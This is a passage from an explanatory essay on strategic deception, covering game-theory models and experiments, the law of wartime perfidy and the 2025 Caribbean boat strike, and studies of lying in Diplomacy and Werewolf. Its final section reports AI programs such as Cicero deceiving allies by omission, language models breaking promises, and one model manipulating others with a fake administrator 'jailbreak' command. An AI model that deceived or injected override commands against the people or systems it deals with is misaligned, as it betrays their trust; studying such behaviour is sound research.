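Hendricks and McAfee class Normandy as a case of unreliable reports. Crawford objects that the faking took few resources relative to the forces involved, and that their model treats the two sites as interchangeable. Hendricks and McAfee also analysed a version in which one site was easier to attack and found the same general behaviour, but the attacker still chooses his site at random. Their model can therefore explain why there was a feint and why it partly worked, but not why it was at Calais. The evidence on how much the faking took is mixed, since the boats fit Crawford's account and the bombing fits Hendricks and McAfee's.

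### Targets who know only averages

Crawford's believers follow a fixed rule and learn nothing from what they observe, while the players who draw inferences do so perfectly. *Towards a Theory of Deception* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2005), an early version of the theory mentioned in the first section, models targets who fall between the two. They update their beliefs by Bayes's rule but know only how each kind of opponent behaves on average across a group of situations.

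In their example, two players play the following zero-sum game twice. The numbers are what the row player wins and the column player loses.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 5 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 7 |
| B | 5.5 | 0 |

With ordinary equilibrium play, the column player loses about 7.8 over the two rounds. Suppose instead that half the row players are "coarse" and always play U, while the other half are rational and play U first, then D. The column player knows that coarse players always play U and that rational players play U half the time, but she treats these averages as if they held in each round.

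When she sees U in the first round, she puts the probability of a coarse opponent at (1/2)/(1/2 + 1/4) = 2/3, but she has learned nothing, because both kinds always open with U. She now expects U again with probability 5/6, so she plays R, which loses only 3 against U. A rational opponent plays D and wins 7, for a total of 12 over the two rounds. She loses 10 on average, although she could have kept her expected loss to 7.8 by randomising. He gave up half a point to set up the deception, because she played L in the first round and B would have won him 5.5.

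Ettinger and Jehiel connect her mistake to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to underestimate how much a person's behaviour depends on the situation. An opponent may act like the harmless type because the game is still at an early stage.

German counter-intelligence tried something similar during the war. It captured radio transmitters from the Red Orchestra, a Soviet spy network in Western Europe, and used them to send Moscow accurate and important information, presumably so that Moscow would believe a falsehood when it mattered. The plan failed when the network's captured leader, Leopold Trepper, got a warning out.

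Ettinger and Jehiel modeled their experiment on this episode, to study senders who tell the truth until the key moment. The experiment ran for 20 periods, and the fifth counted five times as much as the others. One sender in five was a machine that always told the truth. The rest were people, who receivers knew lied about half the time overall. After four truthful messages in a row, a receiver who assumes that people lie half the time in *every* period will put the probability that the sender is a machine at 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 1/16) = 0.8, just before the important fifth period.

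In this version, 27 per cent of senders used the tactic. That is more than equilibrium allows, because deceivers can't outnumber the honest machines if receivers understand what is going on. The share hardly changed when the experimenters halved the number of machines or doubled the weight of the key period, although in equilibrium it would change in both cases.

Ettinger and Jehiel could reproduce most of the results by assuming that three quarters of the subjects reasoned coarsely, a figure they chose to fit the data. It did not fit all the results. When the game stopped straight after the key period, only 5 per cent of senders used the tactic, and the model can match this only by assuming a much larger share of coarse senders.

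### Step-by-step reasoning in the laboratory

Economists now call Crawford's hierarchy of simple types the level-k model. Level 0 is honest as a sender and credulous as a receiver, level 1 responds to level 0, level 2 responds to level 1, and so on. In Crawford's game, each higher level switches the message between truth and lie. When the message is a number, each higher level exaggerates more, which makes the levels easier to tell apart.

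Wang, Spezio and Camerer tested this in *Pinocchio's Pupil* (2009). A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and sent a number to a receiver, who then chose a number. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver's choice exceeded the secret number by a set gap of 0, 1 or 2. Both players knew the gap, which varied over 45 rounds. If the gap is 1 and the secret number is 2, a level-0 sender reports 2 and a level-1 sender reports 3. A level-1 receiver who hears 3 subtracts 1 and chooses 2, so a level-2 sender reports 4 to allow for that.

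Senders almost always told the truth when there was no gap. With a gap, they reported the number 1 in only 8 per cent of 208 rounds. Yet their messages revealed more than equilibrium predicts, even with a gap of 2, where the only equilibrium is babbling. The level-k model can explain this. If senders add a fixed amount to the truth, their messages still depend on it, at least until the messages reach the top of the scale. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar excess honesty among subjects in Taiwan.

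Many other models could produce the same messages, so Wang and colleagues also recorded where senders looked on the screen. Senders tended to look at the payoffs needed for the level of reasoning their messages suggested. Their pupils also widened more when they told bigger lies, which could be a sign of guilt or mental effort. A receiver with access to the eye data could have earned 16 to 21 per cent more.

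People might also reveal too much because they dislike lying. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tried to separate the two explanations by pairing subjects who shared a role and having them advise each other how to play. The advice showed what they expected their opponents to do. In a game about a secret colour, senders told the truth more often than equilibrium predicts, and the vast majority of this honesty was the best response to what they expected of the receiver. Their honesty in a separate task with no opponent poorly predicted their honesty in the game.

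Subjects also played a game about *intentions*, the kind Crawford models, and the excess honesty did not appear in it. The best-known laboratory evidence for level-k reasoning therefore comes from a different kind of game from the one the Allies and Germans played. The result doesn't refute Crawford, since truth-tellers and liars can cancel out in the average, and the advice did show a wide range of beliefs about opponents.

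### Fitting the types after the fact

Crawford himself raises the worry that a theorist who may choose the players' mistakes can explain almost anything, because equilibrium is one definite standard and players can fall short of it in endless ways.

One of his own examples, from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, shows the problem. The defeated general Cao Cao must flee by either a good road or a bad one. His pursuer Kongming waits on the bad road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao takes the fires for a trick, chooses the bad road and walks into the ambush. He disbelieved a true message, whereas the Germans seem to have believed the Allies' false one. The level-k model can fit both stories by assigning the characters different levels, with Cao Cao at level 2 and Kongming at level 3, but it doesn't predict a general's level in advance.

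The modeler also chooses how the lowest-level player behaves. Level-k models of games with messages start from an honest player, whereas those of games without messages usually start from one who acts at random. Crawford defends starting from honesty, arguing that people first take in a message's literal meaning, even when it comes from an enemy, but describes the evidence as limited. Models of coarse reasoning have the same weakness. Jehiel (2026), in *Analogy-Based Expectation Equilibrium and Related Concepts*, says that in nearly all applications so far the theorist has assumed which situations a player groups together, and lists explaining those groupings as future work.

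*Are we strategically naïve or guided by trust and trustworthiness* compared level-k reasoning with a model in which people value being trusting and trustworthy, and found that the trust model fit data from earlier experiments better. Lafky and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, though the two papers studied different games.

Eye movements and written advice best answer the objection because they are evidence about reasoning that is independent of the choices the model is meant to explain. They can show that people in a laboratory think in steps. But Crawford's account of D-Day also depends on how many steps generals take, and he assumes three believers for every inverter, a ratio nobody has measured.

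## The law of war: permitted ruses and prohibited perfidy

The inflatable tanks of Operation Fortitude were lawful, but a soldier who pretends to surrender and then shoots his captor commits a war crime. The false surrender is a crime because it misleads the captor about whether the law obliges him to hold his fire, whereas the tanks misled the Germans about where an army was.

### Article 37

Article 37 of *Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an adversary "by resort to perfidy". An act is perfidious if it invites the adversary to believe that the law of armed conflict protects him, or obliges him to protect someone else, and is done with the intent to betray that belief. The article's examples are pretending to surrender, to negotiate under a flag of truce, to be wounded or sick, or to be a civilian, and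 using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral state.

The same article allows ruses of war, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. A ruse may mislead the enemy or induce him to act recklessly, provided it breaks no other rule of armed conflict and does not invite him to trust in a legal protection.

Perfidy is therefore much narrower than deception in Sobel's sense, which requires neither intention nor harm. A soldier who plays dead until a patrol has passed deceives the patrol, but he does not violate Article 37 unless he uses its trust to attack or capture its members. The Ukrainian Red Cross, in *What Is Perfidy and Why Is It Prohibited under International Humanitarian Law?*, gives an example of perfidy in which a fighter pretends to be wounded and kills the person who comes to help.

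Some deceptions are illegal without being perfidious. Article 38 forbids misuse of the red cross emblem even if nobody gets hurt. Article 39 forbids wearing the enemy's uniform during an attack, although the uniform does not suggest that its wearer has special protection. Article 39 does not change the customs of naval warfare, which allow a warship to sail under a false flag as long as it raises its own before opening fire.

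### Why some signals need protection

In a zero-sum game, the receiver should ignore cheap talk, but surrender can work between enemies because their interests partly coincide. The soldier who surrenders wants to live, and his captor would usually rather take a prisoner than keep fighting. False surrenders destroy this arrangement if they become common enough.

Suppose a soldier sees an enemy raise his hands, and count the value of shooting him as zero. Holding fire is worth 1 if the surrender is genuine and costs 9 if it is false, because the soldier may then die. If a fraction f of surrenders are false, holding fire is worth on average

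(1 − f) × 1 − f × 9 = 1 − 10f

Holding fire has a positive expected payoff only while fewer than one surrender in ten is false. If 90 enemy soldiers really surrender and nine others pretend to, holding fire is the best response. With eleven pretenders, the best response is to shoot at everyone who raises his hands, including the 90 whose surrender is real.

But if soldiers always shoot, pretending to surrender has no advantage, so the two sides may settle into a mixture of strategies, as in poker. Suppose that, compared with fighting on, a pretender gains 1 if the soldier holds fire and loses 3 if he shoots. In this equilibrium, soldiers shoot at a quarter of the people who surrender, which is the rate at which a pretender breaks even, and one surrender in ten is false. In another, worse equilibrium, soldiers shoot at anyone who raises his hands, so nobody does.

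A false surrender makes the enemy distrust real ones, which endangers people who had no part in the trick. A plywood aircraft, by contrast, makes the enemy distrust the sight of aircraft, and no wounded person's safety depends on that trust. A poker bluff makes opponents distrust bets, which harms only people who chose to play. *Toward Clarifying the Gap Between Prohibited Perfidy and Ruses* describes the purpose of the ban on perfidy as preventing the erosion of humanitarian law through malicious claims to its protections.

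Punishing pretenders helps by making soldiers less likely to shoot at surrendering enemies. If the prospect of punishment halves the gain from a successful trick, a pretender breaks even when soldiers hold fire six times in seven. Soldiers then shoot at one surrendering enemy in seven instead of one in four. The share of false surrenders stays at one in ten, because it depends on the soldiers' payoffs. The pretending stops only if the punishment cancels the whole gain.

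The law also forbids soldiers to attack anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender. If the penalty makes shooting a genuine surrenderer worse by 2, soldiers will hold fire until a quarter of surrenders are false. That protects the 90 who surrender genuinely, but it leaves room for 30 pretenders instead of 10. Punishing only the soldiers who shoot would therefore encourage false surrenders, so the law needs the ban on perfidy as well.

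A similar argument applies to civilians, whose signal is their ordinary appearance. Corn (2023), in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy*, explains that when fighters do not distinguish themselves from civilians, their enemies are more likely to mistake civilians for fighters and attack them. The Protocol therefore requires combatants to distinguish themselves during an attack and while preparing for one. Where the fighting makes this impossible, a combatant must at least carry his weapons openly during the engagement and while the enemy can see him deploying for it.

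### The aircraft of 2 September 2025

On 2 September 2025, US forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean that the Trump administration said was smuggling drugs. The first strike killed nine people, and a second killed two survivors on the wreckage. *US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, January 2026) reported that the attacking aircraft had no military markings and carried its munitions inside the fuselage. It flew low enough for the people on the boat to see it, and the boat turned back towards Venezuela before the first strike. The plane's transponder, a radio device that identifies an aircraft, was broadcasting a military tail number.

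The Washington Post confirmed the civilian paint scheme in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. plane used in boat strike was made to look like civilian* (2026). According to its sources, the plane belonged to a fleet that the Air Force keeps in civilian colours for when it does not want military grey to be seen, and had not been painted specially for this attack.

Todd Huntley, a former military lawyer, argued that the strike was perfidy even if the administration's claim to be at war with drug cartels is accepted. He thought such a plane could be used legitimately, for example in a hostage rescue where the crew might need weapons for self-defence, but that attacking from one while relying on its civilian appearance was unlawful. Steven Lepper, a retired Air Force general and lawyer, said the strike would be a war crime if the people on the boat failed to take evasive action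 or surrender because the disguise tricked them. The US military's manual lists pretending to be a civilian and then attacking as an example of perfidy. Geoffrey Corn told Salon (2026) that the critical question was whether there was a credible reason for using an unmarked aircraft other than to exploit its apparent civilian status.

*Perfidious planes?*, a post on the Duke University blog Lawfire, replies that an aircraft's civilian appearance does not amount to perfidy without a specific intent to betray the target's trust. A crew with that intent would hardly broadcast a military identity. The post also cites an earlier New York Times article in which a source said the people on the boat had spotted a military aircraft stalking them. If so, they did not trust the aircraft to be civilian, and the crew could not have betrayed that trust.

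Just Security, an online forum on national security law, agrees that the attack would not have been perfidy, for two further reasons. US forces could attack such boats without risk, so it is unclear what a disguise would have gained them. The ban also arguably covers only deception meant to kill or wound people, and the target here may have been the boat and its cargo.

The argument about the target looks weak, because the Post had reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved killing the passengers before the operation began. The transponder is also less decisive than the Duke post suggests. An aircraft can identify itself correctly by transponder and still mislead people who have no receiver, and several experts told Savage and colleagues that the people on the boat probably had none. The boat's turn is better evidence against perfidy, though a smuggler might turn away from any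 plane that came in low. The public evidence shows that the plane looked civilian, but not why the military chose it for this strike.

Even if the attack was not perfidious, it may have broken another rule of war. Just Security notes that only military aircraft may carry out attacks, and that most countries' manuals require such aircraft to have military markings. Proving a breach of this rule would not require proving an intention to deceive. It is less clear whether the rule applies in conflicts between a state and an armed group.

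Before the second strike, the two survivors looked upwards and waved their arms. The commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, told lawmakers that he had looked for signs of surrender, such as a waved cloth or raised arms, and did not interpret the waving as surrender. If the men thought the plane was civilian, they may have been waving for help. The law of war forbids attacking shipwrecked people, whether or not they surrender.

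All these arguments apply only if there is an armed conflict. The administration says the United States is in one with a secret list of 24 gangs and cartels. Such a conflict requires an organised armed opponent and violence of a certain intensity, and Just Security finds that the situation on 2 September met neither condition. In peacetime, the ban on perfidy does not apply and international law does not prescribe how a state must mark its military aircraft, but a state also may not kill people as enemy combatants. Just Security concludes that the strike violated the right to life and may have been murder. Human Rights Watch, in *New Questions on September US Boat Strike*, considers the whole campaign a series of extrajudicial executions.

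The charge of perfidy therefore depends on the administration's defence. If that defence fails, the killings were unlawful whatever the plane looked like, so the disguise matters much less.

The same disagreement affects the count of civilian deaths. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) gives the campaign's toll after a year. A Pentagon report covered in *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) put civilian deaths at zero. The administration classes the people on the boats as combatants.

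### What the rule leaves open

Article 37 forbids killing, injuring or capturing by perfidy, so a trick that fails may not violate it. Corn thinks this weakens deterrence and proposes making attempted perfidy unlawful too. The surrender example supports him, because a soldier who survives a false surrender, and everyone he tells about it, will trust the next one less, just as if the trick had worked. The requirement that perfidy cause the harm also matters for the 2025 strike. If the people on the boat recognised a military aircraft, the disguise did not cause their deaths, even if someone had intended it to.

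The Protocol forbids using perfidy to capture an enemy, but the United States does not accept that customary law also forbids this. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has published a study of customary rules, holds that it does. As Case Matrix Network explains, the statute of the International Criminal Court makes treacherous killing and wounding crimes, but not treacherous capture.

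The United States never joined the Protocol, but its manual defines perfidy in nearly the same words, and customary law binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. The freedom to use ruses is also customary. *Deception (Rules 57–65)*, a chapter of the ICRC study, traces it back to the Lieber Code, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War. The chapter finds that this freedom also applies in civil wars, although negotiators dropped it from the treaty on such wars at the last moment to simplify the text. Most authorities hold that the ban on perfidy applies in civil wars too. The US manual discusses perfidious attacks only in wars between states, so its position on civil wars is somewhat unclear.

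The International Cyber Law Toolkit's *Perfidy and ruses of war* applies the same elements to deception by computer. The attacker must invite trust in a protection that the law of war specifically provides, intend to betray that trust, and kill or injure someone as a result (or capture them, in the ICRC's view). It would be perfidy to lure an officer to a meeting with a forged message from a relief agency and kill him there. It would not be perfidy to use the same forgery only to wipe his hard drive, because the ban does not cover damage to data or property. Either use could lead officers to distrust messages from relief agencies, which would endanger real relief workers. False ship-tracking signals are also a problem. By old custom, a ship raises its true flag before firing, but an enemy beyond the horizon cannot see the flag.

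### Enforcement

One incentive to comply is combatant immunity. A captured soldier who has followed the laws of war is a prisoner of war, and his captors may not prosecute him for fighting. Corn points out that this incentive has gaps. Members of armed groups in a civil war cannot claim immunity even if they wear uniforms, so they gain no legal protection by giving up disguise. Some experts also think a state's soldiers keep their immunity even if they do not distinguish themselves from civilians.

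Prosecutions have resolved few of these gaps. Case Matrix Network finds no international case law on the crime of treacherous killing or wounding in civil wars, although the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia recognised that the ban applies in such wars. The United States has brought such a charge against a Guantanamo detainee over al-Qaeda's attack on a US Navy ship in 2000, in which the attackers acted friendly while bringing a hidden bomb alongside.

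A state relies mostly on its forces' own lawyers to keep them within the law. Savage and colleagues report that the planners of the boat strikes excluded many of the military lawyers who would normally take part, and that Hegseth had earlier dismissed the services' top lawyers. The Pentagon replied that every aircraft goes through a legal review before use. Such a review can establish that an aircraft is lawful to own, but whether its use is perfidious depends on the mission, as Huntley's hostage-rescue example shows. The military has since switched to recognisable military aircraft for the strikes. *Command and Consequence* (Russell, 2026) cites a May 2026 report that the Pentagon's watchdog would evaluate the campaign.

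## Diplomacy and Werewolf: lying in games whose rules allow it

Players of the board game Diplomacy spend most of their time making promises to one another, and the rules let them break any promise. The game has no equivalent of the law of war's ban on faking a few signals, such as raised hands, which exists because people die when soldiers stop believing those signals.

In Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power, and a player wins by holding 18 of the map's 34 supply centres. Each turn begins with negotiation, when any two players can talk privately, and then all seven issue their orders simultaneously. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province normally fails without support from another unit, which may belong to another player. Players therefore need allies to gain territory, but they usually have to attack them to win.

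In the party game Werewolf, also called Mafia, a few players are secretly werewolves and know one another. The rest are villagers, who know only their own role. Each night the werewolves kill someone, and each day the survivors talk and vote on whom to exile. The villagers win if they exile every werewolf, and the werewolves win once they are as numerous as the villagers. The video game Among Us has the same structure. Impostors kill crewmates, who can win by ejecting all the impostors or by finishing a set of tasks.

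### Why players listen

The rules of Diplomacy don't bind players to their promises, so promises between outright enemies would be worthless. But two players who both want Russia out of Sweden have no reason to mislead each other about how they will force it out, and they need to talk because their orders have to match.

Allies in Diplomacy will deal with each other again next turn, which can make their promises credible. Suppose an alliance is worth 1 to each partner for every turn it lasts, while betrayal brings 3 at once and ends the alliance for good. A player who expects more than three turns of alliance, counting the present one, does better to keep her word, so her partner can believe her. Her promises become less credible late in the game, or whenever a single betrayal would win it. In practice, partners don't know which turn will be their last together. If they did, each would plan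 to betray the other on that turn, and would therefore want to do it a turn earlier, and so on back to the start.

*Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, a study of Diplomacy-playing programs, describes agents that agree on joint plans through binding contracts. Human players cannot make binding contracts and must rely on each other's interests.

In Werewolf, everyone claims to be a villager, so the others learn nothing from the claim. But a werewolf also has to accuse and defend people and vote, and the others can compare these actions with what they learn later. In Among Us, an impostor may say she was working in a room that a crewmate saw her leave. Most speakers in Werewolf are honest, because the villagers are in the majority and want one another to find the truth.

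### How often people lie when the rules allow it

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, asked Diplomacy players to label every message they sent as true or a lie, and to say whether every message they received seemed true or a lie. Senders marked only about 5 per cent of the 17,289 messages as lies. Receivers were poor at noticing the lies, scoring about 0.23 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of lies they caught with the share of their suspicions that were right.

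Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, used similar labels in 24 games in which two to four people played alongside copies of Cicero, a program from Meta. The people sent one another 2,276 messages, and the senders labelled 45 of them as lies. The receivers suspected 162 messages, including five of the lies. They flagged 11 per cent of the lies and 7 per cent of the honest messages, hardly better than accusing at random.

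A lie rate of 2 to 5 per cent seems low for a game famous for treachery. People may dislike lying even when they would gain by it. In *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), the economist Uri Gneezy showed a sender two ways to divide some money, and the sender told a receiver, who could not see the amounts, which one would earn the receiver more. Thirty-six per cent of senders lied when a lie would gain them $1 and cost the receiver $1. Only 17 per cent lied when it would gain them $1 and cost the receiver $10, and 52 per cent lied when both amounts were $10. Other subjects, who could choose a division without saying anything, took the selfish option much more often (66, 42 and 90 per cent of the time), so many people would evidently take the money but not lie for it.

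*Preferences for Truth-Telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined data from 90 experiments with more than 44,000 participants. In a typical experiment, a person rolls a die in private and receives more money for reporting a higher number. The experimenter cannot tell whether any one person lied, but can compare the average report with the average expected if everyone were honest. Participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the die paid its number in dollars, this would mean an average payment of about $4.10, compared with $3.50 if everyone reported honestly and $6 if everyone reported a six. Abeler and colleagues conclude that people want both to be honest and to appear honest.

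A rule that permits lying should weaken both motives, since a Diplomacy player who lies has not behaved badly and the other players expect lies. The low lie rate does not contradict this, because most Diplomacy messages offer no opportunity for a profitable lie, whereas every sender in Gneezy's experiment had one. Half of the 8,878 utterances that Wongkamjan and colleagues coded from Diplomacy games were not about moves. A player may also send many true messages so that her ally will believe one false one, as the senders in Ettinger and Jehiel's experiment did.

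Some evidence suggests that honesty in these games is mostly strategic. Players in the Cicero games marked 5.3 per cent of their messages to the program as lies (273 of 5,151), compared with 2.0 per cent of their messages to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that players did not expect Cicero to hold a grudge. If so, they lied more to the player they thought less likely to punish them later. But people may also feel less guilty about lying to a machine, and the figures fit both explanations. Lafky and colleagues found that honesty in a task without an opponent poorly predicted honesty in a game, which favours the strategic explanation.

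### Cicero, the program that was meant to be honest

In 2022, Cicero became the first program to play Diplomacy in ordinary English at the level of strong human players. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) describes how Cicero combined a planner that chose moves with a language model that wrote messages.

The poker programs of the time had learned by playing against copies of themselves. This works badly in Diplomacy, because a program trained only against itself learns to play in ways that make no sense to human allies. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained Cicero on human games, including 40,408 with dialogue, and penalised the planner for departing too far from human play.

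Cicero had to decide how much to believe other players, but it did not try to classify their messages as true or false. It predicted what each player would do by combining two things, namely what people usually do after such a conversation and what would benefit that player. In simplified form, the predicted probability of an action is proportional to

τ × exp(Q/λ)

where τ is the probability that a human would take the action after this conversation, Q is what the action is worth to the player, and λ is a number that sets how much weight habit gets relative to self-interest.

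Suppose that England can either attack or withdraw, that attacking is worth 0.3 more, and that λ is 0.3. If England has said nothing and people in its position attack half the time, attacking gets a weight of 0.5 × e, or 1.36, against 0.5 for withdrawing, so Cicero predicts an attack with probability 73 per cent. If England has promised to withdraw, and people who promise this attack only 10 per cent of the time, the prediction falls to 23 per cent. It stays above 10 per cent because Cicero also takes into account what England would gain by attacking. With λ at 0.1, which gives self-interest more weight, the prediction would be 69 per cent despite the promise. Crawford's believers and inverters, by contrast, react only to the message.

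Cicero based its messages on an "intent", the moves it planned to make that turn and the moves it wanted from the player it was addressing. Bakhtin and colleagues trained the language model to write messages that fitted such intents, which they inferred using games where players seemed to be telling the truth about their orders. Experts read its messages in 126 situations and judged 93 per cent consistent with its plan. A filter then caught about two thirds of the messages that contradicted the intent.

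Cicero played 40 games in an online league between August and October 2022. Its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of players with more than one game. Meta did not tell the opponents during the games that one player was a program, and none of them said so in the game chat. Bakhtin and colleagues concluded that they had reached this level while keeping Cicero "largely honest and helpful". The team's Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, said that Cicero might change its mind after making an agreement but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents".

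Critics dispute this with examples from Cicero's games. In one, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to help England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they could go ahead. A change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero made the promise to England after agreeing to the plan with Germany.

Cicero's design suggests how this could happen. Its planner supplied intended moves only for the current turn, while a model that imitated people supplied the intents for later turns. Cicero's promises about later turns were therefore not tied to its plans, and the people the model imitated sometimes lied.

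Cicero also had a filter that estimated how each candidate message would change the other players' behaviour, and discarded those that made Cicero's planned move less valuable. If Cicero meant to attack England, this filter would tend to remove any message that revealed the attack. Withholding that information is deceptive in Sobel's sense, though not a lie. So the claim that Cicero was honest is reasonably accurate for lies about the current turn, but Cicero was built to deceive by omission.

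The 24 games studied by Wongkamjan and colleagues give some support to the claim that Cicero was more honest than people. A program compared what players said they would do with their actual orders. By its count, Cicero broke a commitment in 0.76 per cent of its messages to people, while people did so in 1.5 per cent of their messages to one another. The program was crude. Only about half of the broken commitments it flagged were real, and it could not recognise a false offer of a long-term alliance. Even so, the players suspected 14 per cent of Cicero's messages of being lies, twice the rate for messages from people. They knew that a machine was playing and became quite good at identifying it, so they may have suspected its messages because of who sent them rather than what they said.

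Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its messages were not the reason. It persuaded people to change their planned moves in 11 per cent of its attempts, compared with 21 per cent when people tried to persuade one another. In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres to a player's result, too little to distinguish from zero. By comparison, being dealt France rather than Russia, a middling country, added 2.8 centres.

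### Diplomacy without special training

General-purpose language models can now play the full game without training on it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) converted the board into text and had each model play France in 20 games against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 did best.

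Duffy and colleagues measured four models' willingness to break promises over eight games each. One instance of GPT-4o picked out France's promises, and another judged whether France's next orders fulfilled them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises and Kimi-K2 51 per cent. The models broke between 10 and 30 per cent of their promises to stay neutral, but about 60 to 78 per cent of promises to support a unit or join an attack.

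These percentages aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76, which is a share of all messages rather than of promises. They also don't separate dishonesty from incompetence. Staying neutral usually requires doing nothing, while supporting an ally requires giving the right order to the right unit, and the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the models' orders as invalid. A clumsy but honest player would therefore produce much the same pattern, which Duffy and colleagues interpret as a sign that the models understand which promises are disadvantageous to keep. Their check on the judging used only GPT-4o, at three settings, so it shows that the judge was fairly consistent but not that it was right.

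To measure skill, Duffy and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which every other country regarded Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a specified method. Lying improved a country's attitude in 11 per cent of attempts. Sincere apologies also did fairly well, while appeals to reason, fairness or empathy achieved almost nothing. The most effective method, at 31 per cent, was a "jailbreak", a diplomatic message containing a fake administrator's command to obey. This is closer to marking the cards than to bluffing, because it bypasses the country's judgement and attacks the program that plays it. All the targets were copies of one small model, Mistral-Small, and a model better at detecting deception might have resisted both the lies and the command.

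One result suggests that even non-binding promises can restrain a player. In games without negotiation, o3 scored about three points more than Kimi-K2, but with negotiation the gap almost disappeared. Other players rated their relations with o3 as unusually good, and Duffy and colleagues suspect that this made o3 less willing to take territory from them.

### Hidden roles

In Among Us, a model can't choose whom to befriend, because the rules make the impostor everyone else's enemy. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger (2026) ran 1,100 text-only games with four to eight players, all controlled by Meta's Llama 3.2. After someone reported a body, the survivors had three rounds of discussion and then voted.

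The impostors mostly equivocated, giving vague or hedged answers they could defend later, and seldom said anything plainly false. They equivocated more when other players pressured them, but it rarely helped them win. The impostors still won most games, and won more often when there were more of them. The crew's chances rose with the number of players it ejected and hardly changed with the amount of discussion. The impostors' wins are weak evidence of skill at deception, because the crews were bad at turning discussion into votes.

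*MINDGAMES* (2026), by the organisers and participants of a competition at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference, covers 944 programs from 76 teams in four games, including a six-player version of Mafia. Several teams reported that their models, too, avoided explicit lies, even when playing the mafia. The mafia still had the easier job. One team raised its program's win rate as a villager from 16 to 60 per cent, while its win rate as mafia stayed between 88 and 96 per cent.

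The Mafia rankings are weak evidence of either skill. Half of the games in the final stage contained an error, such as an attempt to protect a dead player, so a program could rank higher by making fewer mistakes than its opponents.

Both studies assigned the roles, so neither could measure willingness to deceive. In *LieCraft*, Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2026) designed a card game of the same name to measure it. At the start of a mission, five players secretly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperators earn points by advancing the mission and identifying defectors. Defectors know everyone's role, and earn points by playing harmful cards and escaping accusation. The players shuffle the cards before revealing them, and bad luck alone would produce enough harmful cards to sabotage about 9 per cent of missions with no defector, so a defector can always claim to be innocent.

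Olson and colleagues ran more than 1,000 games with twelve models, most of which newer versions have since replaced. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose to defect only 5 per cent of the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash 80 per cent. Yet Claude was the most successful defector, winning nearly half the time, while Gemini was the best at identifying other defectors. Willingness to defect evidently does not go together with skill at it, though Claude's success may be somewhat inflated because a player who seldom defects can wait for favourable circumstances.

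Among the twelve models, those that accused more accurately also tended to deceive better. This could mean that both tasks draw on the same ability, or only that some models understood the game better than others. When Olson and colleagues classified the deceptive statements, outright falsehoods made up at most 9 per cent of any model's total. Most models most often steered the discussion, while the two Gemma models always shifted blame onto others.

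### A player who wants to look guilty

In ordinary Werewolf, a villager can do well by voting against whoever seems most suspicious, without thinking about what each player wants. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester, who wins if the others vote to exile him, in which case everyone else loses. The Jester therefore wants to look like a werewolf, and voting against the most suspicious player can make him win.

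Each game had two werewolves, a Jester and seven players on the villagers' side. Suppose the Jester looks as suspicious as the werewolves, and the village exiles one of the three each day. The villagers win only if both werewolves are exiled before the Jester, which has a probability of 1/3. A werewolf is in a better position than the villagers because she knows who the other werewolf is. If someone else attracts a lot of suspicion, she knows he is either a villager or the Jester, so she should be very careful about voting against him.

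Mittal ran 60 games using GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3, with one model playing every role in each game. The Jester won 55 per cent of the games, the villagers 37 per cent and the werewolves 8 per cent. GPT-4.1's werewolves voted against the Jester on the first day in 60 to 70 per cent of their games and so helped to defeat themselves, although they had been warned in their instructions that a suspicious player might be the Jester. In GPT-4.1's 20 games, the villagers won six times, each time after the werewolves had killed the Jester at night.

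Mittal also replaced the Jester with an ordinary villager in games played by GPT-4.1. The villagers won all eleven of these games, but only 35 per cent of comparable games with a Jester. GPT-4.1 was therefore very bad at deceiving as a werewolf and very good at it as a Jester, probably because its players look suspicious when they have something to hide. Looking suspicious exposes a werewolf, but it is enough for a Jester to succeed.

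The losers may have failed to recognise the Jester, or they may have recognised him and failed to act on it. Mittal had DeepSeek-V3.1 read the public transcripts of 54 games and guess each player's role. It identified villagers 84 per cent of the time but the Jester only 25 per cent, no better than choosing at random among the four roles. Mittal concludes that nothing in the transcripts distinguishes a Jester from a werewolf. This goes too far, because DeepSeek was one of the models that had trouble with the game, and a better reader might find clues it missed.

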